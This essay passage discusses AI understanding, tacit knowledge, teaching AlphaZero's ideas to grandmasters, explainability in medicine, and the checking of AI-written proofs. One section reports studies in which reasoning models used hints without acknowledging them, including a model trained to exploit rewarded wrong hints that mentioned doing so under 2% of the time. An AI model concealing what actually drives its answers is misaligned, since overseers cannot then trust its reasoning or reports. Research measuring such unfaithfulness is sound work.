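An ability-based account treats understanding as a kind of competence, so it doesn't distinguish a lack of understanding from a limit to competence. On this account, KataGo understands Go except for rings. But this treats very different failures alike. Without outside knowledge, even a perfect reasoner couldn't have learned from the pneumonia records how asthma patients would fare at home. It could at most have noticed that the records were insufficient. KataGo had all the information it needed to judge a ring correctly, so its failure is much better evidence of a missing idea.

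How easily a failure can be fixed is also a useful test. It separates GPT-5.6 Sol, which needed only two new settings, from the Go programs, which needed new training for each variation of the ring. Nobody has applied this test in detail to potemkin understanding, though it would be easy to check whether reminding a model of its own definition improves its examples.

For someone relying on a system, it may matter more whether the system's confidence falls when it reaches the limits of its competence. A forecaster can turn to a physics-based model when an AI model signals that a storm is unlike those in its training data. If KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning had dropped to 60% when a ring began to form, a human partner could have saved the stones. Since the estimate usually stayed above 99% until it was too late, the partner would have had no reason to check the position.

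## Can an AI be effective through knowledge that humans cannot share?

KataGo is superhuman at Go although it lacks an idea that any beginner can explain. Conversely, a program can win because of something that no person knows. Such a program would be effective without a shared explanation of why its actions are right. People, too, often act well on knowledge that they can't put into words.

### Knowing more than we can tell

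The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". Philosophers use the term "tacit knowledge" for what people know but cannot fully put into words. For example, most people can recognise a friend's face in a crowd, but few could describe it well enough for a stranger to pick it out.

Polanyi's best-known example is riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers towards that side, and the curve holds her up. In a steady turn, the radius of the curve is

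r = v²/(g tan θ)

where v is her speed, θ is the angle at which she leans and g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 5 metres per second and a lean of 10 degrees, the radius is about 14.5 metres. At half that speed, it is about 3.6 metres. Hardly any cyclist knows this formula, and learning it doesn't help a beginner stay upright. So people can have the skill without the explanation, or the explanation without the skill.

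Tacit knowledge can still pass from one person to another. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser. No laboratory succeeded using only written accounts, and those that succeeded had also been in contact with people who had already built the laser.

People also give wrong reasons for their own choices. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a test in which shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of stockings was the best. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but none gave position as a reason. When the researchers asked about position, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

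In another test, people memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and then named a detergent. The words made them more likely to say Tide, but they said they chose it because they liked the box or their mother used it. According to *The limits of introspection*, only a third accepted that the words might have affected them, even after hearing what the experiment was about.

Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their choices. When asked for a reason, they look for a plausible one, using general beliefs about why people do such things. People who only read about an experiment tended to suggest the same reasons as the participants, as we would expect if the participants had no inside information.

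*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) disputes this reading, arguing that sceptics about introspection draw the wrong lesson from the stockings study because they misidentify what introspection is supposed to reveal. A shopper might be right that the last pair felt softest to her without knowing that its position made it feel that way. But she still could not say what caused her choice, so a competent person's explanation may not describe how her competence works.

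### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

If people can pass on skills that they can't describe, perhaps machines can pass on such skills to people. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) tested this with AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and became much stronger than any human. The aim was to find ideas that AlphaZero uses and people don't, and teach them to some of the world's best players.

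Like KataGo, AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The researchers took two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, and collected positions where the two versions chose different moves. The right move in such a position probably depends on something the program learned late in training.

For each position, the researchers compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with lines that it had considered and rejected. They then looked for a pattern in the network's activations that was at least as strong along the preferred line at every step:

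v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every move t

Here z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the lists of activations after move t in the preferred and rejected lines, and v is the list of weights that defines the pattern. Many patterns pass this test, so the researchers chose the one with the smallest total weight, which usually involves only a small part of the network. For example, if a single activation were always higher along the preferred line, the pattern might consist of that activation alone. The researchers reversed the inequality for plans that work by avoiding something.

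Most of these patterns were no use for teaching, so the researchers filtered them twice. For the first filter, they took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right move in positions where a given pattern mattered. They trained it on some of those positions, tested it on others, and kept the pattern only if it learned more than it did from random positions. This removed 97.6% of the patterns. The second filter kept only patterns that the researchers could reconstruct more accurately from AlphaZero's games than from games between human grandmasters. It removed 27% of the remaining patterns, leaving fewer than 2% of the original set.

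Four grandmasters, including current and former world champions, each received puzzles based on three or four of the surviving concepts. They first tried some puzzles without help, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

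| Grandmaster | Correct before the lesson | Correct after the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four grandmasters improved, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds. They did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two. If the lessons had no effect, at least eight of the ten changes would still be gains about one time in 18. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12 for this average, which looks too small, because eight gains, three ties and two losses with that average imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain would then be less than three times its standard error, rather than seven times.

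The grandmasters might also have learned only that the answers tended to be unusual, and started looking for unusual moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that grandmasters look for such moves anyway. A second group of grandmasters who studied random positions from AlphaZero's games would have helped test this explanation. The researchers made that comparison with their AI students but not with people, and they call the study a proof of concept.

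### What the grandmasters learned, and what they didn't

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, to g5. Black attacks it by advancing a pawn to h6, and the bishop retreats to e3. The detour's only apparent effect is to put Black's pawn on h6. A few moves later, White gives up the queen, worth nine points by the usual count, for a knight and a bishop worth six together. White would be losing after this trade without that pawn move, but stands better because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king exposed.

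Strong players already know about both parts of this plan, provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but the combination surprised the grandmaster. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

It's less clear what the concept itself is. In another of its puzzles, White improves the positions of the queen and rooks over several moves, then sacrifices a pawn next to its own king. Schut and colleagues describe the idea the puzzles share as using tactical threats for long-term ends, but they doubt that this description captures the concept. They also point out that describing a new idea in ordinary words makes it resemble old ones, and that a truly new idea may need a new word.

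So even when the teaching worked, it didn't clearly produce a shared explanation. The grandmaster may have gained a better sense of when to consider such moves without being able to put it into words. If so, he or she gained tacit knowledge from a machine, like the knowledge the laser builders had to visit a working laboratory to get.

We can't tell from the experiment how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, because the grandmasters saw only concepts that another program had already learned from examples. Many of the rejected patterns were probably familiar ideas or applied to a single position. We also can't conclude much from the five concepts on which nobody improved, since each player had limited time and only about four puzzles per concept to learn from.

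### Untranslated, too large or foreign

Humans may lack a machine's knowledge because nobody has translated it yet, because there is too much of it for a person to hold in mind, or because it uses concepts that people don't have.

Go is a good example of AI knowledge that humans lacked at first but could learn. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) examined 5.8 million moves that professional players made between 1950 and 2021, and used a Go program to rate their quality. Quality had changed little for decades but rose after superhuman programs appeared, and players also tried more new moves. Some players probably just memorised the programs' moves, and a Go program is bound to rate moves like its own highly. Even so, people clearly learned from the programs, although the programs never explained their moves.

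Endgame tablebases, by contrast, contain more than anyone could learn. A tablebase lists the correct result for every chess position with up to a certain number of pieces. Programmers calculate these results by working backwards from checkmate. The seven-piece tablebase covers about 424 trillion positions, and looking at one every second would take about 13 million years. In one of these positions, the winning side needs 549 moves to force checkmate against the best defence. Chess writers who have played through such wins describe most of the moves as incomprehensible, although anyone who reads chess notation can read an entry without translation.

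Size by itself doesn't prevent sharing, though. King and rook against a lone king has tens of thousands of positions, but a beginner can learn a method in an afternoon that wins every winnable one. The 549-move win is hard to share because nobody has found a short method for it, and we don't know whether one exists.

The clearest evidence of concepts that people lack comes from image recognition. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Andrew Ilyas and colleagues altered photographs too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make a network classify a dog, for example, as a cat. They labelled that picture "cat" and trained a new network only on pictures altered and labelled in this way, nearly all of which look mislabelled to a person. The new network still put ordinary photographs in the right one of ten categories 63% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.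 The invisible changes must therefore have contained real information about how cats look in photographs.

Showing that people don't share a machine's knowledge is much easier than showing that they can't. In 2018 Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google reported that a network could distinguish men from women in photographs of the back of the eye, with an AUC of 0.97. Eye doctors had known of no way to do this. If somebody works out which features the network used and teaches doctors to see them, the knowledge was untranslated rather than foreign. If nobody does, it may be foreign, or the right person may not have tried.

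### Accurate protein shapes without an account of folding

We should check that a machine has knowledge before we ask why that knowledge hasn't reached people. AlphaFold 2, another Google DeepMind program, predicts the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds in the cell, and its shape largely determines what it does. In a 2020 competition to predict unpublished structures, AlphaFold 2's median error for the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best method's was 2.8 ångströms. Two of AlphaFold 2's creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

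AlphaFold gets much of its information from evolution. Suppose that, across many related species, a change at position 20 of a protein usually comes with a change at position 85. The two positions probably touch in the folded shape, so a change at one has to compensate for a change at the other. The program combines many such clues with what it has learned from more than a hundred thousand known structures.

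Biologists can learn the chain's final shape from this, but not how it folds into that shape. In 1969 Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that the chain can't try every shape as it folds. If each of 100 links could take only three positions, there would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ shapes, but many proteins fold in less than a second. Carlos Outeiral, Daniel Nissley and Charlotte Deane (2022) compared laboratory evidence about folding with the intermediate steps that AlphaFold 2 and seven other programs take in building a structure. Those steps were worse predictors of how proteins fold than a trivial rule based on facts such as the length of the chain.

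AlphaFold's successors also do badly on some "what if things were different?" questions. Matthew Masters and colleagues (2025) changed proteins so that a small molecule should no longer bind to them. AlphaFold 3 and similar programs often still placed the molecule in its old position.

James Roney and Sergey Ovchinnikov (2022) found that AlphaFold 2 could judge the quality of proposed structures without any evolutionary data. They think it has learned roughly which shapes are stable. If so, it has learned part of the explanation for why proteins take the shapes they do. But it probably contains no good account of how they fold, in which case there is no such account to translate into human terms. Biologists can still use the predicted shapes, much as a navigator can use Kepler's laws without knowing why planets follow them.

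### What a language model can put into words

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) found that only a small part of what goes on inside a language model is in a form that the model can report. This may limit how much people can learn by asking a model what it knows.

The researchers work at Anthropic and mainly studied one of its models, Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each word in the model's vocabulary, they calculated which pattern of activations makes the model more likely to produce that word, either immediately or later. They averaged across 1,000 texts to find the pattern that tends to lead to the word in general. These "word patterns" can reveal intermediate steps that never appear in the answer. For example, when the model completed a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the pattern for "spider"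 became active before the model answered 8. When the researchers replaced it with the pattern for "ant", the model answered 6.

They then measured how much of the model's internal representation of a concept consists of such patterns. They recorded its activations when it was about to talk about a concept such as football, and separated the part that word patterns could reproduce from the rest. That part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variation. But when the model was prompted to think of a sport and name it, that part affected the answer more than the rest did. Swapping it for the equivalent part of another concept in the same category put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest.

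Much of the remaining 93% seems to be low-level information about grammar and the layout of the text. The method also misses concepts that take a phrase to express, because it finds only those that have a single word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary. The result therefore doesn't show that 93% of the model's knowledge is beyond words.

Still, the model can use information in one form and report it in another. The researchers gave it text with lines of roughly equal length and asked it to continue. It broke its lines in about the right places, but no number appeared among its active word patterns. When they replaced every pattern for a number in the forties with one for a number in the sixties, the line breaks didn't move. When they asked the model how long a line was, number patterns appeared and it correctly answered 46. The same replacement changed this answer to 65. Results were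 similar across 11 passages.

The researchers saw a similar result with eight passages in different languages. After they swapped the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French", the model identified a Spanish passage as French, and named Victor Hugo when asked for an author who wrote in the passage's language. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish.

In these cases the model resembles Polanyi's cyclist, because the information that guides its actions is not the information it draws on for its reports. Unlike most cyclists, it could also state the relevant fact correctly when asked. Anthropic did this research on its own models. A write-up called *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, which provides a modest outside check.

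### Explanations that sound right

A language model can also give a fluent but wrong explanation of how it reached its answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by combining a rough total with a separately calculated last digit. When Lindsey and his colleagues asked how it had got 95, it described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1.

This isn't surprising, because models' training text includes many descriptions of how people add but none of what happens inside a neural network. Models learn to produce explanations as they learn to produce other text, and training can make an explanation sound convincing without making it match the calculation. The shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's study also gave explanations that would have sounded reasonable coming from anyone.

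In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often models that write out their reasoning before answering mention a hint they used. They gave the models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. If a model switched to the hinted answer, it had almost certainly used the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1's did in 39%.

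Reasoning that failed to mention the hint was longer on average, so the models weren't leaving it out to save space. The researchers also trained a model in six settings where following a wrong hint earned a reward. It learned to follow the hint more than 99% of the time, but in five of the six settings it mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

These figures come from early 2025 models answering questions where a hint made reasoning unnecessary. On harder problems, a model may need to write out its steps to reach the answer. Gurnee and colleagues found some evidence of this when they suppressed the strongest word patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its performance on school maths problems fell much further when it had to answer immediately than when it could write out its working. The written steps seem to have replaced something the model would otherwise have had to track internally. So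 reasoning that a model relies on to get an answer is better evidence of how it works than an explanation it gives afterwards.

An account of how a model got its answer can be inaccurate and still be a good explanation of why the answer is right. Carrying the 1 shows that 36 and 59 make 95, and anyone can check it. But this explanation won't help predict which sums the model will get wrong, because those errors depend on the method it really uses.

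### Do capable minds arrive at the same concepts?

How much of a machine's knowledge people could share depends partly on whether capable minds tend to develop the same concepts. Wentworth, who proposed the stricter version of the good regulator theorem, has argued that they often do because of how the world is structured. For example, a balloon contains too many molecules to track, but a few quantities, such as temperature and pressure, summarize almost everything about them that matters at a distance. The concept of temperature would therefore help any mind, human or not, predict what balloons do.

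AlphaZero provides some of the best evidence for this view. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath et al., 2022) found that many human chess concepts could be predicted accurately from the network's activations, although the program had never seen a human game and its training did not reward playing like a person. Many of these concepts became detectable at about the same stage of training, while AlphaZero's knowledge of openings was also developing quickly.

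Similarities between language models and people are weaker evidence, because the models learned from human writing and could have picked up our concepts from it. Comparisons between different kinds of network avoid part of this problem. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Minyoung Huh and colleagues (2024) tested whether networks that process images and networks that process text represent the same items as similar. Better language models matched the image networks more closely, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the networks are converging on a single representation of the world. But the highest score was only 0.16, where 1 is perfect agreement, and the researchers don't know whether the gap is due to noise or real differences.

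There is also direct evidence that AI and human concepts can differ. The patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found in photographs help networks recognise cats, but people can't see them. KataGo judges rings of stones without the simple idea that a beginner would use. In one of the layers that Schut and colleagues examined, AlphaZero's activations vary in about 5% more independent ways on its own games than on grandmasters' games. The researchers take this as a sign that AlphaZero's games contain ideas missing from human ones. The measure is crude, though, because it depends on how AlphaZero's network encodes the human games, not on what the grandmasters were thinking.

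McGrath and colleagues' result is also compatible with large differences between AlphaZero's concepts and people's. They mostly looked for concepts that people had already named, and a network could contain many of those and others too. Schut and colleagues suggest reasons why AlphaZero would have others. It puts less weight than people do on how many pieces each side has, and switches more readily between parts of the board. It also learned to play the best move available, while people often play to exploit an opponent who is tired or short of time.

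Both views can be right, but about different concepts. Wentworth's argument about the balloon works because ordinary observers can't track every molecule, so they all need the same summary. The argument is weaker where a machine can keep details that people have to discard. A chess player needs the idea of a trapped king to play an endgame, but a tablebase with 424 trillion entries doesn't, because it stores the result of each position.

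## When does success depend on people being able to follow the reasons?

A chess player with a tablebase can win an endgame without knowing why any of the moves work. Her coach can't rely on it in the same way, because he succeeds only if she plays better without it. An AI therefore has to give people an explanation they can follow when the goal includes someone's understanding, but not when they can judge success from the result alone.

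### Judging by results

If a program gives 83 and 97 as the factors of 8,051, anyone can multiply them to confirm the answer without knowing how the program found it. Few answers are that easy to check, but people can often check a program's record over many answers. A forecaster can compare yesterday's forecast with today's weather, and a laboratory can compare the protein shapes AlphaFold predicts with its own measurements. This works well if results arrive soon, success is easy to recognise and there are many similar cases, so it works badly for a decision that a government takes only once.

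In teaching, by contrast, giving a student the correct answer can hinder learning. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students maths practice with or without GPT-4 (*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, 2025). Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than students without one, but 17% worse on a later exam that everyone took without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers raised practice scores even more and did not significantly lower exam scores.

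Some decisions also need reasons because the people affected are entitled to them. In 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the case of an Austrian customer whom a phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer had a right to an intelligible explanation of how the system had used the personal data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. A lender with an extremely accurate program could still fail this requirement, since nobody can contest a refusal without knowing the grounds for it.

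Whether scientists need an explanation depends on their goal. A drug designer may want only the final shape of a protein, while a biologist who studies misfolding diseases wants to know how the protein folded into that shape.

### Should doctors trust what they can't explain?

Patients want treatments that work, which suggests that test results should be enough in medicine. The philosopher Alex John London defends this view in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and they still know little about why lithium helps people with bipolar disorder. Theories of how the body works are often incomplete or wrong, so London thinks tested accuracy should count for more than explanation. If hospitals insisted on explainable programs that were less accurate, some patients would be worse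 off.

Medical history strongly supports him. In the 1980s, doctors gave some heart-attack patients drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because irregular heartbeats can lead to sudden death. Everyone could follow this reasoning, but the treatment was killing people. In a trial published in 1991, 63 of the 755 patients on two of these drugs died over an average of ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo.

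The best objection is that a drug trial tests what happens when doctors give the drug, while developers usually test a program on old records. This is how a program can learn the false rule that asthma protects pneumonia patients and still pass its tests. London's answer is to test each system in exactly the way doctors will use it. That seems right, but a trial would reveal such a rule only after harming some patients, whereas a doctor who can read the rule can reject it before anyone tries it.

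Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, therefore wants models that people can read from the start. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argues against the common practice of building an opaque model and then adding a second program to explain it. If the explanation matches the model in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and nobody knows which cases those are. If it always matched, it could replace the opaque model.

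Rudin also denies that readable models have to be less accurate. COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts have used to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again, can draw on more than 100 facts. She describes a model that is about as accurate and has only three rules. It predicts another arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three previous offences.

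Her argument is strongest for data like these, where each column in a table already means something. A pixel in an X-ray means nothing by itself, and the most accurate programs for images are large neural networks. Rudin replies that researchers should try to build readable models for images too. Her group has designed networks that classify a picture by comparing parts of it with parts of pictures from their training data, and these were about as accurate as ordinary networks on pictures of birds and cars. But a person may see which two parts the network compared and still not know why it rated them as similar.

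Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma take a third position in *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* (2021). They think a doctor can be justified in believing a program's result if the process that produced it is reliable, even if nobody can follow that process. Evidence of reliability includes tests of the software, checks that small changes in the data don't greatly change its results, expert knowledge, and its record in earlier use. They add that a trustworthy result isn't enough for a doctor to decide what to do, because the decision also depends on what the patient wants.

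But a process can be reliable in one place and not in another. Epic, which makes hospital software, had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its program to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. When Andrew Wong and colleagues (2021) tested it on more than 38,000 stays at a Michigan hospital, the AUC was 0.63, and the program missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis. Durán and Jongsma could reply that a reliability test exposed the failure without any need for an explanation. This is a good reply as long as every hospital runs such tests and repeats them when its patients or procedures change.

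All three positions require testing, so the disagreement is about cases the tests didn't cover. Rudin's proposal is most useful in those cases, if people who can read a model notice when it is wrong.

### Do explanations improve decisions?

People often miss a system's mistakes even when they can see its reasons. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) asked people to estimate the prices of New York flats with advice from a simple formula. Some participants could see how much weight the formula gave each feature of a flat, while others saw only its answer. Those who could see the weights were no better at judging when to follow the advice, and they were worse at correcting the formula's large mistakes about unusual flats, apparently because they had too much to look at.

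Clinicians have done only slightly better with explanations. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 clinicians descriptions of patients who were struggling to breathe. On their own, the clinicians diagnosed correctly 73% of the time. Advice from a good program raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when it came with a picture showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the program. Advice from a deliberately biased program lowered their accuracy by 11.3 points. Accuracy still fell by 9.1 points with the pictures, even though they highlighted areas that had nothing to do with the disease and so should have revealed the bias.

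In a 2024 review of 106 experiments on people working with AI, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone found no significant evidence that explanations improved their combined performance. Most of these experiments used programs that highlighted inputs or listed their weights, so the finding may not apply to chatbots that can argue with a doctor in plain English.

Explanations seem to help when they make an answer easier to check. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) asked people to solve mazes with an AI's help, and found that explanations reduced blind trust when the answer would otherwise have been hard to check. A person can trace a route drawn through a maze to see whether it hits a wall, but can't confirm pneumonia that way from a coloured patch on an X-ray. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld proposed that most explanations fail to improve decisions because they don't make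 the answer easier to check.

AI systems now produce mathematical proofs that computers can check but people can't follow, even though a proof should be the ideal explanation, since its purpose is to let a reader check that a statement is true.

### What mathematicians want from a proof

In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), the mathematician William Thurston argued that mathematicians succeed when they help people think more clearly about mathematics, and that producing theorems is only one way to do this. He gave the example of the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with a computer that checked well over a thousand cases. Thurston thought that most people who complained about the proof accepted the theorem but wanted to understand why it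 was true.

As a young man, Thurston quickly proved a series of striking results about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Within a few years, most other mathematicians had left the subject. He thought his papers were partly to blame, because they recorded what he had proved without teaching others the way of thinking behind it. In his next field he put more effort into explaining that background, even though it meant proving fewer theorems himself.

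In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. No mathematician could match that output. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. An average result took as much computing power as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time, while a specialist may need weeks to read one difficult paper.

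### What a computer check guarantees

Many of the manuscripts came with code in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs in complete detail. A small program called the kernel accepts the code only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that this is very different from asking one chatbot to mark another's work, because the kernel involves no guesswork. Programmers have also written versions of the kernel in several languages, so an error in one is unlikely to appear in the others.

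If the kernel accepts a proof, the statement written in the code is almost certainly true. It may not be the statement that people have in mind, though. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives an example with Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy

aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ

when n is greater than 2. Someone might write this in Lean for all "natural numbers", which look like the right choice but include zero in Lean. The statement is then false, because a, b and c could all be zero. The kernel would reject any proof of this version. But if a slip made a statement easier instead of false, the kernel would accept a proof of the easier statement without complaint.

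Buzzard counted 290 OpenAI theorems that come with Lean code, but in about 38 of these the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed the code proved more than that. Without those 38, about 35% of the manuscripts have code that states their main result. OpenAI's repository gives a figure of about 42% of main results, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), so Buzzard and OpenAI may be counting differently.

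The check also says nothing about the paper that people read. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show this with the claim that

x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1

ChatGPT was asked to turn a written "proof" into Lean. The proof factorises the left side as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong, since at x = 0 this gives −1 while the left side is 1. ChatGPT instead used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced code that the kernel accepted. Lean confirmed that the claim is true, but the written proof is still wrong.

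The same thing can happen in important papers. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations for the flow of a fluid can break down. Bastounis and colleagues compared the paper with its Lean code and found that they differ. At one point the paper claims to control a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, while the code needs five. At another, the code reaches a different bound by a different argument. The researchers say the code is no evidence that the paper is right, though they don't claim that the paper is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Anders Hansen, one of the three researchers, thinks the code solves the problem. OpenAI said its models may have found two separate proofs.

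Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can faithfully translate every mathematical text into code, because the ambiguities of ordinary language make this harder than problems that no computer can solve. Experts can still compare a particular paper with its code, but the result suggests that they can't leave the comparison entirely to software.

### Where the checking stood in late November

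The most thoroughly checked of these results is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a claim about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with Claude and released it on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it. The statement came from Mathlib, Lean's main library, where experts had already examined it, and two tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several independent checkers accepted the proof. Two of these checkers have been formally proven unable to accept a false proof.

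This deals with the first weakness, a wrong statement, about as well as possible. The second hardly arises, since Alpöge released code and a four-page note instead of a full written proof. The Clay Mathematics Institute still listed the problem as unsolved as of 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The institute's million-dollar prize requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

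The 722 manuscripts are much less certain. OpenAI withdrew three within a day, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, the cause was a wrong sign in one paper that two others relied on, and OpenAI revised 14 more. None of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code. Buzzard wrote in November that nobody had systematically run the necessary tests on the papers that do have it, though he expected them to pass. Andrew Sutherland of MIT told Scientific American that most of the results would probably be correct or fixable, but that some unchecked proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones.

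Checking a proof may also not help if people disagree about what its statement means. In October, OpenAI claimed a proof that Yang-Mills theory, which physicists use to describe forces between particles, has a sound mathematical basis. Five physicists examined the 1,147 pages privately for about a month before the release. The mathematical physicist Peter Woit then complained in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that their assessments mainly confirm that the Lean code agrees with the written claims. He objects to the claims themselves. OpenAI described one construction as a completion of the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles, but it has no Higgs field, which the Standard Model needs. Woit is a fierce critic of the release, but his objection is about whether that description is accurate, which no proof-checking kernel can test.

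### Using a theorem without understanding it

People can use a theorem without reading its proof. In 1976 Gary Miller described a fast test for whether a number is prime, which is always right if a general form of the Riemann hypothesis holds. Nobody could prove that hypothesis, so Michael Rabin changed the test to use random choices, producing the Miller-Rabin test. Alpöge's code also covers the form that Miller's method needs. If the code is correct, programmers can trust Miller's original test without knowing anything about the proof.

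Mathematicians can benefit in the same way. OpenAI's manuscripts include a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. The number theorist Dongryul Kim told the Financial Times that the proof had removed technical difficulties from his work, although experts haven't yet verified it and he doesn't know whether anyone understands it. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026) reports his remarks and those of Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London, who called the Riemann proof largely a victory for human mathematics because it builds on structures that people created, but insisted that knowing why something is true matters as much as knowing that it is.

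For people who share Thurston's aim, the work has barely begun. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge as saying he published "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". Many of OpenAI's manuscripts are hard to read, even for specialists. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague tried to read a solution to one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. More than two dozen Fields medallists signed an open letter warning that the AI companies' race to solve problems threatens the purpose of mathematics, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*.

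Others were delighted with the release. Infobae reports that Michael Douglas of Harvard called it the start of a new era, and that Hector Pasten said the papers he looked at cited other authors better. Some of this disagreement is about quality, which varies a lot between manuscripts. But much of it comes from people wanting different things, since a proof that satisfies someone who wants to know whether a conjecture is true may be useless to someone who wants to know why.

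Formal checking can also help people understand a proof. In 2020 Peter Scholze, another Fields medallist, asked for help with one of his proofs because he still had small doubts. Slides from Lean (2026) describe how a team led by Johan Commelin used Lean as a guide to verify and simplify the proof before they fully understood it. People had written that proof and could explain what they had been trying to do. It's less clear how well the method would work on 17 million lines of machine-written code. Even when the mathematics is familiar, people may learn little from a machine's formal version. Claude agents recently wrote 13 million lines that prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles had proved in the 1990s. Buzzard, who has a grant to formalise the same theorem, said that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat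 by hand says Claude did it*.

### When AI can read people better than people can read AI

Traders and negotiators, unlike proofs, react to the people who study them. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, a paper for the Jackson Hole meeting of central bankers in August, Brunnermeier (2026) considers what might happen when an AI agent understands people but they don't understand it. He calls this "asymmetric understanding".

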